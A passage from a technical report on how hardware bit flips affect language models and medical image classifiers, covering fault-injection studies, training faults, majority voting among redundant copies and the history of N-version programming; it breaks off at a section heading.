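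Language models mostly use shorter formats. The 16-bit format float16 has five exponent bits, and flipping the highest one turns 0.5 into 32,768. The format bfloat16, also 16 bits, keeps all eight exponent bits and has fewer fraction bits instead, so the same flip turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38. Some programs round their weights to 8-bit integers that share a scale. If the scale runs from −1 to 1, one flip can change a weight by at most about 1.

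*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) ranks these formats by how well language models recovered from a flipped bit. Integers did best, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. In float16, flips in the highest exponent bit cut the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi model on a set of yes/no questions from 84% to 63%, while flips in the other bits left it above 80%.

The ranking assumes one flip per run, which may make float32 look better than it is. A float32 copy of a model has twice as many bits as a bfloat16 copy. If every stored bit is equally likely to flip, the float32 copy will have twice as many flips overall but the same number in the highest exponent bit.

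### Where a wrong number fades or grows

A wrong number in an early layer has many more steps to pass through, and several of them can remove the error. Rounding removes the smallest errors, so a product that is off by 0.00000007 usually becomes the same 16-bit number as the correct product. Many networks also clip every negative value to zero, so a fault that turns −1 into −3 has no effect.

Normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, limits large errors but can also damage the correct values. Suppose a layer's values are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and a fault changes the first to 10,000. A common form of normalisation divides each value by the root mean square of all four, which is now about 5,000. The first value becomes 2, which looks unremarkable, but the others shrink to 0.0002 or −0.0002, and the information they carried is practically lost.

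Even so, most such errors never reach the output. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, measured how often a wrong value in one component of a language model changed what the model wrote. The share was generally below 2% for normalisation steps. It was roughly 3% to 6% for the attention steps, which combine information from different words, and for the layers between them. The share was highest for the final layer, which scores each possible token and is followed by almost no steps that could remove an error. In one model, it exceeded 18% for that layer.

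Errors can also grow, because each value in one layer feeds many values in the next. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) describes errors that spread across a large number of neurons and accumulate. Huang and colleagues found that the harm also depends on whether a step expands or compresses the values. One step in each block of Phi expands 3,072 values to 16,384, and a later step compresses them again. Faults in the expanding step did the least harm, and faults in the compressing step did the most, lowering accuracy on the yes/no questions to 77%. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to expansion diluting errors and compression concentrating them.

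The evidence on which layers are most fragile is mixed. In Huang and colleagues' tests, accuracy was stable until the last three or four blocks and then fell. Chai and colleagues found some of the weakest points at the start, including the first layer of one Llama model, where the error rate approached 30%. But Chai and colleagues counted any change in the text, while Huang and colleagues counted only wrong answers to multiple-choice and yes/no questions. An early error may often change the wording without changing the answer.

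Language models can also amplify an error because they write one token at a time and use each token as input for the next. A wrong token therefore influences everything after it, even if the hardware works perfectly from then on.

### How researchers inject faults

Naturally occurring faults are too rare and unpredictable to study in detail, so researchers cause them on purpose. In a fault injection experiment, they run a program normally, run it again with a deliberate corruption, and compare the outputs.

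Researchers first have to choose a fault model, a description of what goes wrong. The usual choice is one random bit flip per run. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes weight faults, which affect the stored parameters, from neuron faults, which affect temporary values. It keeps each weight fault in place for a whole pass through the test images, because a program normally loads its weights only once. *ReaLM* (2025) studies only calculation errors and leaves out memory faults, on the grounds that error-correcting codes can deal with them.

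A model with a billion 16-bit weights has 16 billion places to inject a fault in its weights alone, so researchers test a random sample. If 20 of 1,000 random bit flips change the answer, an estimated 2% of all such flips would do so, give or take about 0.9 percentage points. With purely random sampling, most runs test harmless bits, since only one bit in 32 is the highest exponent bit of a float32 number. *TreeFI* (2026) therefore groups the possible sites by layer, bit position and the size of the stored value before sampling, because the same flip has different effects on different values.

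Each run has one of four results: the output is unchanged, wrong but plausible, or obvious nonsense, or the program crashes. Chai and colleagues use three classes, combining plausible mistakes and nonsense under "silent data corruption". They count any difference from the fault-free text as corruption, so a harmless change of wording goes into the same class as a wrong dose.

### Faults while a language model answers

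Chai and colleagues flipped bits in the values that GPU instructions were about to use, in six small language models with between 124 million and 3.2 billion weights. With one fault per run, an average of 21.7% of runs crashed or produced different text. With eight faults, the figure was 85.6%. If each fault acted independently, eight faults would be expected to disturb

1 − (1 − 0.217)^8 = 85.9%

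of runs, so there is little sign that several faults together do more damage than their separate effects would suggest.

Most of the disturbed runs crashed. In a separate experiment with 3,000 single-fault runs on each model, Chai and colleagues observed 200 silent changes. If that is the total for all six models, about 1.1% of faults silently changed the text. Their results by bit position are consistent with this interpretation. Fewer than 1% of flips in the low bits led to silent changes, compared with up to 24% of flips in the highest exponent bit. In one traced case, a flip in that bit turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37.

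Crashes are common because a GPU also uses numbers as memory addresses. If a bit flip changes an address to one that does not exist, the program stops. If the changed address is valid, the chip stores a correct value in the wrong place, and the program continues with bad data. These address errors caused 11% of the silent changes.

Huang and colleagues tested larger models, with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights, on 13 sets of questions. The table gives the average accuracy (in per cent) of three models on four of these sets, with one bit flipped in each run.

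| Questions | No fault | Wrong calculation at the first token | Wrong weight at the first token | Wrong calculation at a later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no reading questions | 83.7 | 79.5 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| School science, multiple choice | 76.3 | 73.4 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| School mathematics, worked answers | 61.2 | 60.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |
| Programming tasks | 42.4 | 38.5 | 37.4 | 42.0 |

In the yes/no and multiple-choice questions, the first token of the reply is the answer, so a later fault can't change it. A chatbot that replies to a description of symptoms with "emergency", "see a doctor" or "stay at home" would also be vulnerable to a fault at the first token. In the longer tasks, a wrong weight did more harm than a single wrong calculation, because the model kept using the wrong weight for the rest of the reply.

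These falls in accuracy are smaller than the share of answers that changed, because a fault can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. *Enhancement of Deep Neural Network Recognition on MPSoC with Single Event Upset* found that, in image-recognition networks, 24% to 33% of the faults that altered accuracy improved it. The 4.2-point fall on the yes/no questions therefore means that at least 4.2% of the answers changed, and probably more.

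Some designs mask faults better than others. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Huang and colleagues found that such a model tolerated wrong weights better than an ordinary one, because only 20% to 30% of the sub-networks were active and wrong weights in the rest had no effect. A fault in the router can be severe, but the router contains less than 0.1% of the weights.

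### Faults in medical image classifiers

*Is Mamba Reliable for Medical Imaging?* (2026) tested classifiers built on Mamba, a recent alternative to the usual design of language and image models. In the worst case, a single flipped bit reduced accuracy to nearly that of random guessing. This result doesn't show how likely a random flip is to do that much damage.

The typical case is probably much milder. *Machine Learning in Space* (2024) injected 19,800 faults into three U-Nets, networks that mark out regions in an image. These were meant for spacecraft, but hospitals use the same type to outline organs and tumours. Most single flips had a negligible effect. The study also notes that one flip in a high bit can do more damage than several in low bits, which fits the arithmetic for the weight of 0.5.

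Neither result shows what share of faults would change a diagnosis by a hospital's own classifier, because that share depends on how many of the hospital's patients score close to the threshold.

### Faults during training

Two 2026 studies injected faults into training. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates the adjustments to each weight, called gradients.

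Altenbernd and colleagues corrupted matrix multiplications by flipping bits in three language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on prediction error. The forward pass was generally robust, but faults in the backward pass could raise the overall size of the gradients from about 2 to as much as 10^19.

Training programs normally scale large gradients down to a fixed limit. Altenbernd and colleagues found that this safeguard fails when a fault makes the gradients' size infinite. The program divides the limit by infinity, gets zero, and multiplies every gradient by zero, so the model learns nothing from that batch of examples. If thousands of chips are training the model together, one faulty chip can waste the work of all of them for that step.

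Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults during training far more often than they occur in practice, and describe the experiments as stress tests. On average, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps. In the smallest model, faults in one step out of ten clearly worsened the result after 1,000 steps, but faults in one step out of 1,000 made no measurable difference.

Xia and colleagues compared faults in different parts of the attention mechanism. For each word, the model computes a query and compares it with the key of each word it can draw on to set that word's weight. It then uses the weights to combine the words' values, which carry the content. Faults in the values produced large jumps in prediction error that faded as training continued. Faults in the queries and keys produced only small jumps but left the largest errors at the end. An engineer who watched for sudden jumps would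 therefore notice faults in the values but could miss the more lasting damage from faults in the queries and keys.

They also tested how such damage affects a model's output by corrupting ten values at a time, about once per training step, in a Llama model with a billion weights. The resulting model agreed with a fault-free copy about the most likely next token in 94.2% of positions, compared with 99.1% when their protection was switched on. Real faults are much rarer, but the comparison shows that corrupted training can produce a model that still works but gives somewhat different answers.

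### Nonsense and fluent mistakes

If a chatbot replies with a string of random symbols, the patient knows something is wrong and can ask again. Huang and colleagues saw one model switch from English to Chinese after a fault, which would be just as noticeable. A crash is also obvious to the user, though it may cause a delay in an emergency.

An internal fault can make advice wrong while it still reads normally. For example, a parent might ask how much paracetamol to give a child weighing 12 kg. A correct reply might recommend 15 mg per kilogram and work out a dose of 180 mg. If a fault changes the 15 to 50, the model continues from the wrong number and may well work out 600 mg. The multiplication is right, but the dose is more than three times the correct amount.

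Faults may be especially harmful when they affect the numbers in a reply. Huang and colleagues took one mathematics problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token from the 4th to the 64th. At most positions, nearly all the answers were still correct, but at two, accuracy dropped by up to 10%. They suspect such positions hold the numbers used in the calculation, since a fault in a word like "the" rarely changes the reasoning.

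An image classifier returns only a label or a score between 0 and 1, so it can hardly produce obvious nonsense. Even a total breakdown of the arithmetic can stay hidden. Computers mark the result of an impossible calculation, such as infinity minus infinity, with the value NaN ("not a number"). Under the standard rules, "NaN is greater than 0.50" is false, so a program that sends an alert only when the score is greater than 0.50 will send none unless its developers have added a check for NaN.

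A wrong label caused by a fault may also be more dangerous than the model's usual mistakes. In *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning neural network*, Rahman, Laskar and Li found that failures from transient faults could have a greater effect on safety than those from the model's own inaccuracy, with a probability up to four times higher. One possible reason is that a trained model tends to confuse things that look alike, such as two harmless kinds of mole, whereas a corrupted score can favour any label.

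None of the fault-injection studies of language models described here reports the share of faults that lead to a plausible but harmful answer, which is the most important figure for health advice. For Chai and colleagues' small models, that share can be no higher than the share of silent changes, or about 1% of single faults if the 200 is a total. Huang and colleagues count both nonsense and plausible mistakes as wrong answers, so their figures do not separate the two.

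### What injection cannot show

Fault injection estimates the chance that a fault, once it has occurred, changes the answer, but it does not measure how often faults occur. The estimate also depends on how closely the injected faults resemble real ones. *TreeFI* acknowledges that real faults may change several bits at once or be related in time and place. *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Protect Deep Neural Networks from Soft Errors* adds that most methods treat faults as independent and ignore how the hardware arranges data in memory. Neighbouring weights may share a damaged part of a chip and go wrong together.

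The defective GPU that Lei and colleagues studied sometimes returned a large number with the wrong sign. A single bit flip cannot do this to an ordinary value, because both the sign and the exponent would have to change. Phi's average accuracy was 64.0% when Huang and colleagues flipped one bit in a weight, and 61.9% when they flipped two bits in the same weight. A worn chip may also corrupt many calculations during one answer, in which case the results for eight faults are a better guide than those for one.

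A fault can leave the model's numbers intact but flip a bit in the processor's record of which instruction comes next, making it skip a step or run the wrong one. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) points out that simulations that only flip bits in weights cannot reproduce this. Chai and colleagues' method comes closer because it works on the GPU's own instructions, but it is so slow that they tested each model on single examples instead of whole question sets. For the tasks scored by accuracy, they chose examples that the models consistently got right. In such examples, the right answer may lead the alternatives by a larger margin than it would for a typical patient's question.

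Other choices in test design make faults look more harmful than they are. An injection test counts the full effect of a flipped bit in a stored weight, but in a data centre an error-correcting code would normally repair the bit before the program read it.

Huang and colleagues also turned off the random choice of tokens so that they could compare runs exactly, which may hide some of the harm. In the earlier example of the man with crushing chest pain, the model gave a probability of 0.90 to calling an ambulance and 0.10 to resting. If a fault changes these to 0.80 and 0.20, a test without random choice will show no effect, because calling an ambulance is still the most likely answer. In a chatbot that chooses at random, the same fault doubles the share of such patients told to rest, from one in ten to one in five. An engineer who replayed these conversations on healthy hardware, with the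 same random numbers, would see different advice in only one in ten.

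## Redundant copies and majority voting

The fault-injection experiments tested models that run once, with nothing to check the result. An operator can instead run the same model on several machines, give each the same case and compare the answers. This works well against faults that affect one machine at a time. It does not reduce the errors a model makes when it runs without faults, because every copy makes the same ones.

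### Two copies and three copies

Suppose a hospital runs the chest X-ray classifier on two servers. For a patient with a collapsed lung, one server returns a score of 0.81 and the other, which has a corrupted weight, returns 0.31. Comparing the scores shows that something went wrong, but not which server is at fault. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (Flad, Leyer and colleagues, 2026) explains that duplication detects faults but does not correct them, so something outside the pair, such as a reset, has to restore correct service. The survey describes one duplicated circuit that holds its previous output until the two copies agree again. An X-ray server could not safely do that, because its previous output belongs to another patient.

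With three servers, a program or circuit called a voter can pass on the answer that at least two of them give. Engineers call this triple modular redundancy. If one server returns "no finding" and the other two return an alert, the alert goes out and nobody has to wait for a repair. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) applies the choice between two and three copies to machine learning in aircraft, cars and trains. Two copies are enough if the system can switch to a safe state when they disagree, while three allow it to keep working and perhaps exclude the faulty copy.

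The vote goes wrong when faults spoil two or three copies on the same case. Let q be the probability that a fault spoils the answer of any one copy, and assume that the copies fail independently. There are three ways for exactly two copies to fail, one for each copy that could remain healthy, and each has a probability of q²(1 − q). All three fail with a probability of q³. The probability of a spoiled vote is therefore

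3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³.

If three copies fail independently, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the majority will be wrong about 3 times in a million. Halving each copy's fault rate cuts the number of wrong majorities to about a quarter, because that number is roughly proportional to the square of the fault rate. Voting helps only if each copy fails less than half the time. If each copy failed 60% of the time, the majority would be wrong 64.8% of the time.

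Two copies let fewer faults through unnoticed than three do, because both must fail on the same case in the same way. If each copy fails independently on 1 in 1,000 cases, that happens at most once in a million cases. But the two copies also disagree in about 2,000 cases per million, and each time a person or another system has to decide which answer is right.

### From von Neumann to triple modular redundancy

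The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a dependable computer from parts that each malfunction now and then. He proposed feeding the same data into several identical machines and accepting the result that most of them produce. He also saw that the voter is itself such a part. If the voter gives the wrong output with probability v, the result is wrong with probability

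v + (1 − 2v)(3q² − 2q³).

The factor 1 − 2v appears because his signals have only two states, so a voter that errs when the majority is wrong gives the right result. The result can never be more reliable than the voter. In the X-ray example, a voter that erred once in 100,000 cases would cause about 10 wrong results per million, more than three times as many as the double faults cause.

Von Neumann showed that if the voting parts fail more than one time in six, repeated voting moves the result closer to a coin toss. His full proof needed parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time. The number of parts it required also roughly tripled with each step in the longest chain of operations, so a chain of ten steps would need about 59,000 parts. He called this impractical and then studied computers that carry each signal on a large bundle of wires.

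Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, turned the idea into a practical design for military and space computers. They considered a computer that has to run for as long as its mean time to failure, which gives it a 37% chance of finishing without a fault. By their formula, triplicating the whole machine lowers that chance to about 31%, because two of the three copies will probably fail over such a long run. If engineers instead divide the computer into 67 modules, triplicate each one and vote between the copies, the chance rises to 95%, because two faults defeat the vote only if they occur in copies of the same module. The machine is then 3.2 times its original size.

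Their design also has three voters at each point instead of one, so the computer can keep working if one voter fails. But the three results must still be combined into one message on the radiologist's screen, and von Neumann's limit applies to whatever produces that message.

Voting inside the machine would help a neural network too. Suppose that the fault probability of 1 in 1,000 is spread evenly over 50 layers and that perfect voters compare the copies after each layer. The probability of a wrong result would fall from 3 in a million to about 1 in 17 million. However, voting after each layer would not correct the many faults that affect all the copies together.

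### A model that is wrong on 5% of cases

Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of cases even when it runs without faults, and a fault corrupts one answer in 1,000. The table compares one copy with three identical copies over a million cases.

| | One copy | Three copies with a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the healthy model gives anyway | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Further wrong answers caused by faults | 950 | about 3 |
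| Share of all answers that are wrong | 5.095% | about 5.0003% |

Per million cases, faults affect 1,000 of the single copy's answers, but 50 of those would have been wrong anyway, so faults add 950 wrong answers. Voting cuts that number about 330-fold, to about 3. A patient would hardly notice, because the chance of a wrong answer falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A slightly better model, wrong on 4.9% of cases instead of 5%, would prevent about 1,000 wrong answers on a single server, while triplication prevents 947 and needs three servers.

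The example favors voting because it uses 1 in 1,000, the top of the range estimated earlier for silent corruption. If the true figure were 1 in 10 million, one copy would give about one wrong answer caused by a fault in 10 million cases, but the two extra servers would cost the same.

The arithmetic depends on all three copies erring on the same 5% of cases, which is realistic if they have the same weights and input and make no random choices. If each copy instead had an independent 5% chance of error on every case, the vote would cut wrong answers to about 0.7%. Identical copies cannot err independently in this way, which is the reason for voting among different models.

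The estimate also assumes that a spoiled answer is always wrong. In fault-injection tests, faults have sometimes turned wrong answers into right ones. If every fault reversed the choice between "alert" and "no alert", faults would correct 50 of the single copy's wrong answers per million cases, and their net harm would be 900 cases instead of 950.

Finally, wrong answers can win the vote only if they agree with each other. They always agree when there are only two possible answers. If the model chooses among hundreds of diagnoses, two faulty copies will often give different wrong ones, leaving no majority. The voter can report this, so the figure of 3 per million is too high in that case.

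### Faults that strike every copy

The formula assumes that the copies fail independently, which is its weakest assumption. If all three servers share a power supply, a surge can disrupt them all at once. If they loaded their weights from the same damaged file, they will all produce the same wrong score. If the program loses a slice before it passes the scan to the copies, as detector B might, all three analyse an incomplete scan. Engineers call these common-cause failures.

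A simple model assigns a share β (beta) of each copy's faults to causes that strike all the copies at once, and treats the rest as independent. The probability of a spoiled vote is then approximately

βq + 3[(1 − β)q]².

The first term contains q and the second contains q², so when q is small, even a modest β makes the first term larger. At a fault rate of 1 in 1,000, the two terms are equal when β is about 0.3%. The next table applies this to the same million cases.

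| Share of faults that strike all copies | Wrong answers from shared faults | Wrong answers from independent faults | Reduction in harm compared with one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.8 | 334-fold |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 250-fold |
| 1% | 9.5 | 2.8 | 77-fold |
| 10% | 95 | 2.3 | 10-fold |

If one fault in ten is shared, three copies reduce the harm only tenfold, and adding more copies can't do much better. If 1% of faults are shared, going from three copies to five would reduce fault-caused wrong answers only from about 12 per million to 9.5, because nearly all of the remaining errors come from shared faults. Flad and colleagues also conclude that using more than three copies usually has little practical benefit for the cost.

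Good values for β are hard to find. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission maintains a database of common-cause failures at commercial nuclear plants. It includes components with a deficiency that would make them fail when needed, even if they have not been needed yet. Three X-ray servers with the same dormant bug would already count by that standard, if the event also met the regulator's other criteria. Engineers seldom have comparable operating data for software, so a claim of a 330-fold improvement for a medical program relies on an assumption about β that few could check.

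Some software faults can make one copy fail while identical copies work correctly. Avižienis and colleagues consider identical copies suitable for hardware faults, which they assume to be independent, and for elusive bugs if the system can return to an earlier state and try again. They do not consider them suitable for solid bugs, which recur whenever the same input does. For example, three copies of a program that misreads one laboratory's glucose units would all make the same error. By contrast, the bug in Google's compiler that affected Claude depended partly on which requests the chips processed together, so copies in different batches might well have disagreed, and comparing their outputs could have exposed the bug.

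The remedy for shared hardware is to separate the copies. Flad and colleagues describe designs that place them in different parts of a chip, and others that also triplicate the power supply, the input and output connections and the software environment. A hospital could partly do this with three servers on separate circuits, each fetching the scan from the archive independently. If the scanner had already stored a damaged image, the copies would still give the same wrong answer.

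### When one fault defeats the vote

Even a fault in a single copy can make the vote fail. The faulty server may stop responding and leave the voter waiting for a third answer. It may overwrite memory that belongs to the other copies, or return an empty result that the voter counts as "no finding". The protection's coverage is the probability that it works, given that a fault has occurred. Avižienis and colleagues attribute poor coverage to mistakes in the protective mechanism and to faults its designers did not expect, including shared faults where they had expected independent ones.

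High coverage matters because three copies have three times as many faults as one. In the example, a fault strikes exactly one copy in about 3,000 cases per million. If the vote handles 99% of these correctly, the remaining 1% adds about 28 wrong answers per million to the 3 that double faults cause. If coverage fell below about two-thirds, three copies would give more wrong answers than one.

Successful voting can also hide a deteriorating system. Suppose one server has a badly corrupted weight and now misses every collapsed lung. The voter still outputs the answer of the other two, so radiologists notice nothing. But a fault in either healthy server now produces a wrong majority, so faults spoil about 2 answers in 1,000 for patients with a collapsed lung, twice the rate of a single healthy server. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can conceal such a loss of redundancy until it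 becomes fatal, and say practical systems therefore generally combine masking with error detection. For the hospital, error detection means recording every disagreement and checking whether the same server is repeatedly outvoted.

### Running the same case again

Copies can also run one after another on a single server. The server analyses the X-ray twice and compares the results, and a third run can break a tie. Flad and colleagues call this temporal redundancy. It requires more time instead of more hardware, which is acceptable for a scan that waits in a queue for ten minutes but less so for a monitor that has to detect a dangerous heart rhythm within seconds.

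Repeating a computation works best against transient faults that disturb only one run. If a bit has flipped in a stored weight, the second run will probably produce the same wrong answer unless the operator reloads the model first.

Worn and defective chips matter more, because they caused most of the silent corruption that companies traced. Suppose that one server in 100 has a defective chip, which spoils one answer in ten at random. The average is again one spoiled answer in 1,000. If the three copies run on three servers chosen at random, faults spoil about 3 votes in a million, as before. If all three run on the same server, a defective one will spoil 2.8% of its votes, which averages 280 per million over all servers. Voting then reduces the error rate only about 3.6-fold instead of 330-fold. If the chip always fails on the same numbers, running the case on it again doesn't help. An operator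 who can choose should send the second run to another server.

### What copying costs, and copying only part of a model

Measurements on hardware show that full duplication slows calculations and reduces energy efficiency. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) describes a chip that runs neural networks on satellites and can switch between a fast mode and a redundant one, in which half of its circuits repeat the work of the other half. In the redundant mode, calculations take 70% to 90% longer, and the number of operations per unit of energy falls by 52.7%, roughly what one would expect from doing everything twice. Even in the fast mode, the extra circuits make the chip 11.4% less efficient than the original design.

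Engineers can avoid much of this overhead by copying only the parts where a fault would do the most damage. *Timing Fragility Aware Selective Hardening of RISCV Soft Processors* (2026) tested the idea on a small general-purpose processor. Duplicating selected parts used 23% more chip area and 9% more power, while triplicating them used 58% more area and 22% more power. The duplicated version flagged about 82% of the injected faults but corrected none. The triplicated version corrected about 75% by majority vote and flagged another 18%. These figures might be quite different for a neural network.

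A network's weights can also be copied. Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, triplicated only the 1% of weights most important to the output. The two extra copies take up 2% more memory, compared with 200% for triplicating every weight. To find the important weights, they worked backwards from the network's answer, dividing the credit for it among the inputs at each step. If an artificial neuron's inputs add up to 10 and one of them contributes 4, that input receives 40% of the neuron's credit.

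In a network that reads handwritten digits, accuracy then fell by at most 2% under simulated bit flips. When Soroush and colleagues instead protected the 1% of weights with the largest values, accuracy dropped below 30%. The choice of weights matters, but the test probably overstates how well the method works. Their published procedure injects the flips into the critical weights, which the vote protects. It also flips only the second-highest exponent bit, which shrinks a typical weight almost to zero, as it did with the weight of 0.5 in the last section. A flip in the highest exponent bit of an unprotected weight could do far more harm, but the procedure does not test for that.

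Other researchers select whole layers to protect. *SANAI* (2026), which defends networks against attackers who flip bits, injects a few flips into one layer at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. It then protects layers, starting with the most fragile, until it has covered a set share of the weights. In every network it examined, a few early or narrow layers were fragile but held few weights, so protecting them added little overhead. *SANAI* uses error-correcting codes instead of copies, but designers could use the same ranking to choose which layers to duplicate.

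Triplicating only the critical layers may be less convenient in language models. In the injection tests described earlier, the final layer was often the most fragile, and it is usually large because it needs a set of weights for each of tens of thousands of tokens. *ESupNNet* (2026) adds that researchers need a statistically sound injection campaign to identify the critical layers correctly. It also describes a variant of triplication that uses simplified copies, which require fewer resources but mask fewer errors.

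Xia and colleagues instead chose what to repeat according to how easily faults could be noticed. Faults in a language model's queries and keys are hard to notice during training, so their program calculates both twice and compares a short fingerprint of each result. Faults elsewhere in the forward pass usually make the values jump in size, so there the program only checks for jumps and repeats the suspicious steps. The whole scheme, including a safeguard for the backward pass, slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%. It seems sensible for medical software, too, to repeat the calculations whose faults no faster check would reveal. However, the slowdown was measured in training, and the method assumes transient faults, so the comparison would miss a defective chip that makes the same mistake twice.

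### Scores, free text and repeated sampling

Von Neumann's improved formula requires healthy copies to produce the same output. This was not a problem for Lyons and Vanderkulk, because when three outputs can each be only 0 or 1, at least two always match. Voting on X-ray scores is slightly harder because rounding can make healthy servers return different scores, such as 0.81 and 0.80. The voter can take the middle score instead. If the third server returns 0.31, the middle score is 0.80 and the alert goes out.

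Free-text answers have no middle value for a voting system to select. Suppose three working copies of a chatbot answer a man with crushing chest pain. One tells him to call an ambulance, another to ring the emergency number, and the third to get to hospital at once without driving himself. The three answers give much the same advice, but an exact comparison would find no majority.

One solution is to make the copies run identically and vote on each token before any of them continues. The operator gives them the same random numbers and fixes the order of their calculations, since differences in rounding could otherwise make fault-free copies disagree. The first time a fault changes one copy's token, the other two outvote it, and all three continue from the same text. However, the copies have to wait for each other at every token.

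The operator could instead reduce each reply to a category, such as "emergency", "see a doctor" or "stay at home", and vote on the category. This would protect the most urgent decision but not the details. Two replies might both fall under "stay at home" even if one recommends 180 mg of paracetamol for a small child and the other recommends 600 mg.

A third possibility is to have another language model judge which replies agree in meaning. That model would then be the voter, and it would be far less reliable than a circuit that compares bits. If it passed on the wrong reply in one case in 100, it would cause ten times as many wrong answers as the faults it was meant to catch.

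Developers sometimes run one model several times on the same question and keep the most common answer. This resembles triplication but addresses a different problem. A disagreement between triplicated copies points to a fault because they use the same random numbers, but repeated samples use different ones and routinely disagree without any fault. In the chest-pain example, 90% of such patients receive advice to call an ambulance and 10% receive advice to rest, so three healthy samples would disagree 27% of the time. Faults that spoil one answer in 1,000 would be almost impossible to notice among so many ordinary disagreements.

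A majority vote among several samples from the same model can improve its advice even when no component is faulty. If the model wrongly tells 10% of patients to rest, a vote among three samples reduces that share to 2.8%. Voting makes the advice worse when the model favours the wrong answer. If it tells 60% of patients with some rarer symptom to rest when they need an ambulance, a vote among three samples raises that share to 64.8%, and adding more samples raises it further. Three copies using the same random numbers would all give the same answer, so the share would stay at 60%.

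## Different models as a safeguard against wrong answers

Three copies of detector A all miss the same faint tumours because they share the same weights. A vote can catch such a mistake only if the systems voting differ in design. Engineers call such differences design diversity, and their value depends on how often separately built systems make different mistakes. Experiments since the 1980s have found that such systems share many mistakes, so a vote among them usually helps less than it would if their errors were independent, and sometimes does not help at all.

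### Separate teams, one specification

The idea began with conventional software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts that Chen and Avižienis proposed having several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. Each version runs on the same input, and a voter accepts the majority output. If one team forgets a special case and the others remember it, the correct versions outvote the faulty one. Chen and Avižienis called this N-version programming, where N is the number of versions.

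*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early uses of this safeguard. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Two versions were enough because each system could switch to a safe state.

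Using different models makes disagreements harder to interpret. Suppose three models are each wrong on 5% of yes-or-no cases, independently of one another. They will disagree in about 14% of cases even if all three are working properly. Disagreement between identical copies suggests a fault, but different models more often disagree because the patient's case is difficult.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

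Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave the same specification for part of an anti-missile system to 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. One condition was whether a set of points fitted inside a circle of a given radius. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from all of them.

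Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases. They compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. The gap is about 100 standard deviations. In two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

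About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds the numbers. Others handled only one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from both universities shared failures, so these did not come from one lecturer's teaching. The most experienced programmer also made several of the common mistakes.

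Voting among three programs still cut the average failure rate about 18-fold, from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004, according to Knight and Leveson in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. If the programs had failed independently, an average group of three would have failed about once in a million cases instead of 40 times.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avižienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, objected that Knight and Leveson had not tested N-version programming as it was practised at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the passages that Knight and Leveson quote, the critics considered the problem too small, the programming undisciplined and the acceptance test too short. They also pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which 82 faults were removed before acceptance and only one pair of these was identical.

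Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not test independence. Two different mistakes, in unrelated parts of two programs, can cause failures on the same input, and a voter compares only the outputs. The UCLA researchers had not reported how often their programs failed together. Knight and Leveson also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification had prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the programs had little room to differ, while their own specification had left the choice of method open.

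Joseph also objected that a multi-version system gives a wrong result only if the failing versions make similar errors, since otherwise the voter finds no majority and the system gives no output. Knight and Leveson answered that producing no output is also a failure. In medicine, who is right depends on what happens after the models disagree. If three models give three different diagnoses and a doctor takes over the case, the patient may come to no harm, but a patient using a chatbot without a doctor still has no answer.

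The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on independence. They cite *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs in which Kelly himself took part. It also found that failures were not independent. In that study, a vote among three programs lowered the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for their problem, and said that N-version programming might still be worth using.

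Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independent failures for software that must almost never fail, because too many tests would be needed. By the rule of thumb given earlier for clean tests, a claim of one failure in a billion would need about three billion tests without a failure.

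### Why hard cases defeat independence

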